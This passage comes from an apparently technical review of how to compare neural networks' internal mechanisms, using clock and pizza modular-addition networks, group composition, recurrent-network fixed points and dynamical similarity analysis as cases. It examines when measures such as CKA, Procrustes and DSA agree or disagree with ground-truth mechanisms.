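The first two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line. The third is at the centre, where all the lines cross, so the pizza algorithm can't find the answer. Trained networks handle this case by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that opposite numbers in one circle are closer together in another.

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. They examined one with constant attention, which always gives the two numbers equal weight, and one with ordinary attention. They used two measures to tell the models' algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity is how similarly an output score responds to small changes in the two inputs. Distance irrelevance is how little the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs.

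| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 99.4% | 0.17 | Pizza |
| Ordinary attention | 33.4% | 0.85 | Clock |

When the researchers reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its output scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. The pizza and clock labels apply only to networks with circular embeddings, which were about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained.

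### What CKA would detect

The embeddings form circles in both networks, so their shape does not reveal the algorithm. Each circle also has a frequency k, which sets the angle between consecutive numbers at k × 360°/59. The formulas give the linear CKA between idealised layers that contain one circle each:

| Layers compared | Same algorithm? | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of a clock and a pizza, same frequency | No | 1 |
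| Embeddings of two clocks, different frequencies | Yes | 0 |
| Combined inputs in a clock and a pizza, same frequency | No | 0 |
| Combined inputs in two clocks, different frequencies | Yes | 0 |

The zeros arise because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, and a wave in a + b is uncorrelated with separate waves in a and b. CKA can distinguish a clock from a pizza after the networks combine their inputs only if their frequencies match. If the frequencies differ, two clocks look as different as a clock and a pizza.

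Networks often learn different frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) lists the frequencies used by four networks that learned addition modulo 113 from different seeds. Only two of the networks had a frequency in common, which was 56. One used 16, 30 and 56, and the other used 25, 56, 33 and 19. If all the circles were equally strong, the embeddings of these two networks would have a CKA of 1/√12, or 0.29, and those of every other pair would have a CKA of 0.

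### Are they really two algorithms?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They took the units in the first layer after attention, grouped them by frequency, and relabelled the inputs so that they could compare frequencies. Each group's activations would form a circle if the network had already added the angles, and a filled disc if it had only added the two points.

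They found a disc even in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. Two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in one of its groups. The units also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza algorithm.

The researchers then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each unit most. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention were 0.03 apart. Both were 0.17 to 0.20 from a design that kept the two inputs separate. That design's activations formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead of a disc.

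This is good evidence of similar geometry in the first layer, but weaker evidence of an identical algorithm. The two kinds of transformer were 0.77 apart on gradient symmetricity. Some units in the ordinary-attention networks also contained a wave in a + b, as expected under the clock algorithm. This wave may account for little of the variance and still affect the answer, as the hard features did in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the clock representation can't occur under their assumptions, but one of these assumptions, that each unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b, already excludes the product that a clock needs.

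The answer also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. A unit with frequency 15 repeats its response about every 4 numbers (59/15), so if it responds to 20, it also responds to 16 and 24. Units with other frequencies respond to other sets of numbers, and only the correct answer belongs to all of these sets. At this level, clocks and pizzas are the same, although they combine their inputs differently.

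This choice can greatly change how a measure scores on a benchmark. With 50 clock networks and 50 pizza networks, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs contain one of each. A measure that matches every label when the two algorithms count as different would be wrong about those 2,500 pairs if the algorithms counted as the same.

### Two explanations of group composition

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two and a way to undo each combination. Another is the 120 ways of rearranging five items, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

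According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, *A Toy Model of Universality* claimed that the clock algorithm extends to all groups. The clock's rotations can be written as matrices, and multiplying two of them adds their angles. Other groups also have matrices that multiply in the same way as the group's elements combine. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) offers a different explanation, based on cosets. A coset is the set of elements produced by combining one fixed element with every member of a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the 24 rearrangements of five items that move item 1 to place 3 form a coset.

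The two explanations can be hard to tell apart. A rearrangement of five items can be written as a 5 by 5 matrix whose entry for an item and a place is 1 if the item moves to that place and 0 otherwise. The entry for item 1 and place 3 is 1 for exactly the 24 rearrangements in that coset. A unit that tracks this entry could therefore be part of a matrix multiplication or a test of coset membership, and finding the pattern in the network's weights doesn't show which.

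In *A Toy Model of Universality*, the matrices identified as important explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variance in the outputs for modular addition, but only 59 per cent for one network that combined rearrangements of five items and 46 to 68 per cent for three networks trained on the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon. The networks with lower figures may therefore be testing for cosets rather than multiplying matrices. If so, and researchers label them as multiplying matrices, a similarity score that correctly reflects their mechanism could be counted as an error.

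### Same fixed points, different geometry

Researchers can describe a recurrent network's mechanism by how its activity changes over time. They look for fixed points, which are states that stay the same while the input is constant. Nearby activity moves towards a stable fixed point and away from an unstable one in at least one direction.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four architectures and two types of unit. In one task, the networks had to remember whether the last pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative, which gives eight possible combinations. A typical network stored these as eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, with unstable fixed points between them that directed activity to the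 correct corner.

The researchers compared these arrangements by starting each network 100 times near each fixed point and recording where its activity went. The resulting tables of probabilities were very similar across architectures and types of unit. But SVCCA scores grouped the networks by these two properties, and CKA gave similar groupings.

The fixed points were more universal in some tasks than in others. When networks had to add up one noisy signal and ignore another, the arrangement of the fixed points depended on the type of unit, though not strongly on architecture. On that task, SVCCA scored trained and untrained ReLU networks as more alike, on average, than trained networks with different types of unit. Its scores therefore reflected the type of unit more than whether the network could do the task.

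The method requires networks to have the same number of fixed points. In the memory task, the researchers discarded the fewer than 10 per cent of networks that had an unusual number. The discarded networks may have been the most likely to use another mechanism.

A network that has to hold eight memories may not need eight stable fixed points. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks on tasks that included memory and integration, with a penalty for resembling the usual solutions, and found solutions that used oscillating activity instead. Similar fixed points may therefore reflect what ordinary training tends to find, and a researcher can't infer them from good performance.

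### Comparing dynamics directly

Finding and matching fixed points is laborious, and it requires access to the network's update rule. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which uses only recorded activity:

1. Join the activity at each moment to the activity at several earlier moments. This is called delay embedding, and it can recover information about parts of the system that the recording missed.
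2. Reduce the result to a fixed number of uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance.
3. Fit a matrix A that predicts the coordinates at the next moment from those at the current one.
4. Compare the two systems' matrices after the best rotation or reflection C:

DSA distance = the minimum of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C

Procrustes distance rotates the activations themselves, while DSA rotates the rule for how they change. For example, suppose system 1 multiplies its first coordinate by 0.9 and its second by 0.5 at every step. These are its distances from three other systems, using only step 4:

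| System 2 | Rows of A₂ | Same dynamics? | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 with its coordinates swapped | (0.5, 0), (0, 0.9) | Yes | 0 |
| Both coordinates multiplied by 0.9 | (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) | No | 0.4 |
| System 1 in skewed coordinates | (1.3, −0.8), (0.4, 0.1) | Yes | 1.05 |

The last row uses the same skewing matrix as the earlier two-unit example. No rotation can undo the skew, so two systems with the same dynamics get a larger distance than two with different dynamics. Step 2 would correct this example if both systems had passed through corresponding states and no coordinates had been discarded, but it can't correct every change of coordinates.

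### Where DSA and Procrustes disagree

Ostrow and colleagues compared DSA with Procrustes distance on systems with known dynamics:

| Systems | Ground truth | Procrustes | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 networks trained on the three-channel memory task | Same arrangement of fixed points | Separated them by architecture | Gave distances near 0 and did not separate them |
| 300 decision networks of three types | Different dynamics, nearly identical average activity | Did not clearly separate the types | Separated them almost perfectly |
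| A ring of stable states, increasingly distorted | Still a ring | Changed with the distortion | Stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 |

In a fourth test, they cut the ring to make a line. The DSA distance from the line, on a scale from 0 to π, stayed near 0 for partly closed versions and jumped to almost π/2 when the ring was nearly complete.

The memory networks alone would be a weak test, because a measure that always returned 0 would pass. Such a measure would fail on the decision networks, but that test favours DSA because the researchers had chosen the inputs to make average activity match. Procrustes compared only those averages, while DSA used individual noisy runs. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) also found that DSA could separate these systems if its settings, such as the length of the delay, were well chosen.

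In *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) tested the measures on a task made up of simpler tasks. Earlier work had shown that networks solve such tasks by combining the dynamics they use for the parts. The researchers trained some networks on all the parts first and others on only some, and compared them with networks trained directly on the whole task. They expected the fully pretrained networks to be most similar to the directly trained ones, followed by the partly pretrained and then the untrained networks.

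Only DSA gave this order; CKA and Procrustes did not distinguish the groups correctly. But DSA did not detect finer differences in how many parts two networks had practised. It was also the only measure whose distances rose with the gap in accuracy, though they explained 12 per cent of the variance in 3,456 comparisons. The expected order was based on the networks' training and earlier analyses of similar networks, so this test doesn't confirm what each network had learned.

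### Is a rotation the right comparison?

Ostrow and colleagues consider two systems to have the same dynamics if relabelling the states of one turns its update rule into the other's. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) show in *Beyond DSA* that matching the fitted matrices by rotation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the dynamics to be the same.

In one test, researchers took a simple system that moves steadily towards a fixed value and relabelled its states with a wavy curve. The dynamics stayed the same, but the DSA distance, adjusted for the number of coordinates, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8. An alternative method that searches only for valid relabellings never gave a distance above about 0.08. However, the researchers gave this method a family of curves that included the correct one, and someone comparing two trained networks wouldn't know which family to search.

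The opposite error, matching systems that differ, is also possible. For example, one system might shift endless sequences built from two symbols by one place, while another does the same with three symbols. The full, infinite-dimensional operators that DSA approximates match after a generalised rotation. But a shift leaves two sequences unchanged in the first system and three in the second, so no relabelling can make the systems the same.

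DSA may score similar networks as different if they receive different inputs. *InputDSA* addresses this by separating a network's own dynamics from the effect of its inputs. The method in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) learns a nonlinear relabelling, but it requires the systems' update rules, which are available for artificial networks but not for brains.

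### Several explanations can fit one network

Even a complete analysis of a network may not give a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass tests that intervene on the network's activations, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

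For example, the earlier network that used the hidden units "at least one on" and "both on" to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on has at least two explanations:

- It checks "at least one" and "not both". Changing either hidden unit separately has the effect that this algorithm predicts.
- It counts the inputs that are on and checks whether the count is 1. The two hidden units add up to the count, and replacing both with their values for another input has the effect that this algorithm predicts.

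The first explanation is more detailed because it also predicts what happens when only one unit changes. But the second is not false, and a researcher who only wants to know whether the network counts might prefer it.

Another network stores the count (0, 1 or 2) in a single hidden unit. The linear CKA between its hidden layer and that of this network is 0.89 over the four possible inputs. This high score is correct if the ground truth is that both networks count, but a false positive if the ground truth is that only the second one does.
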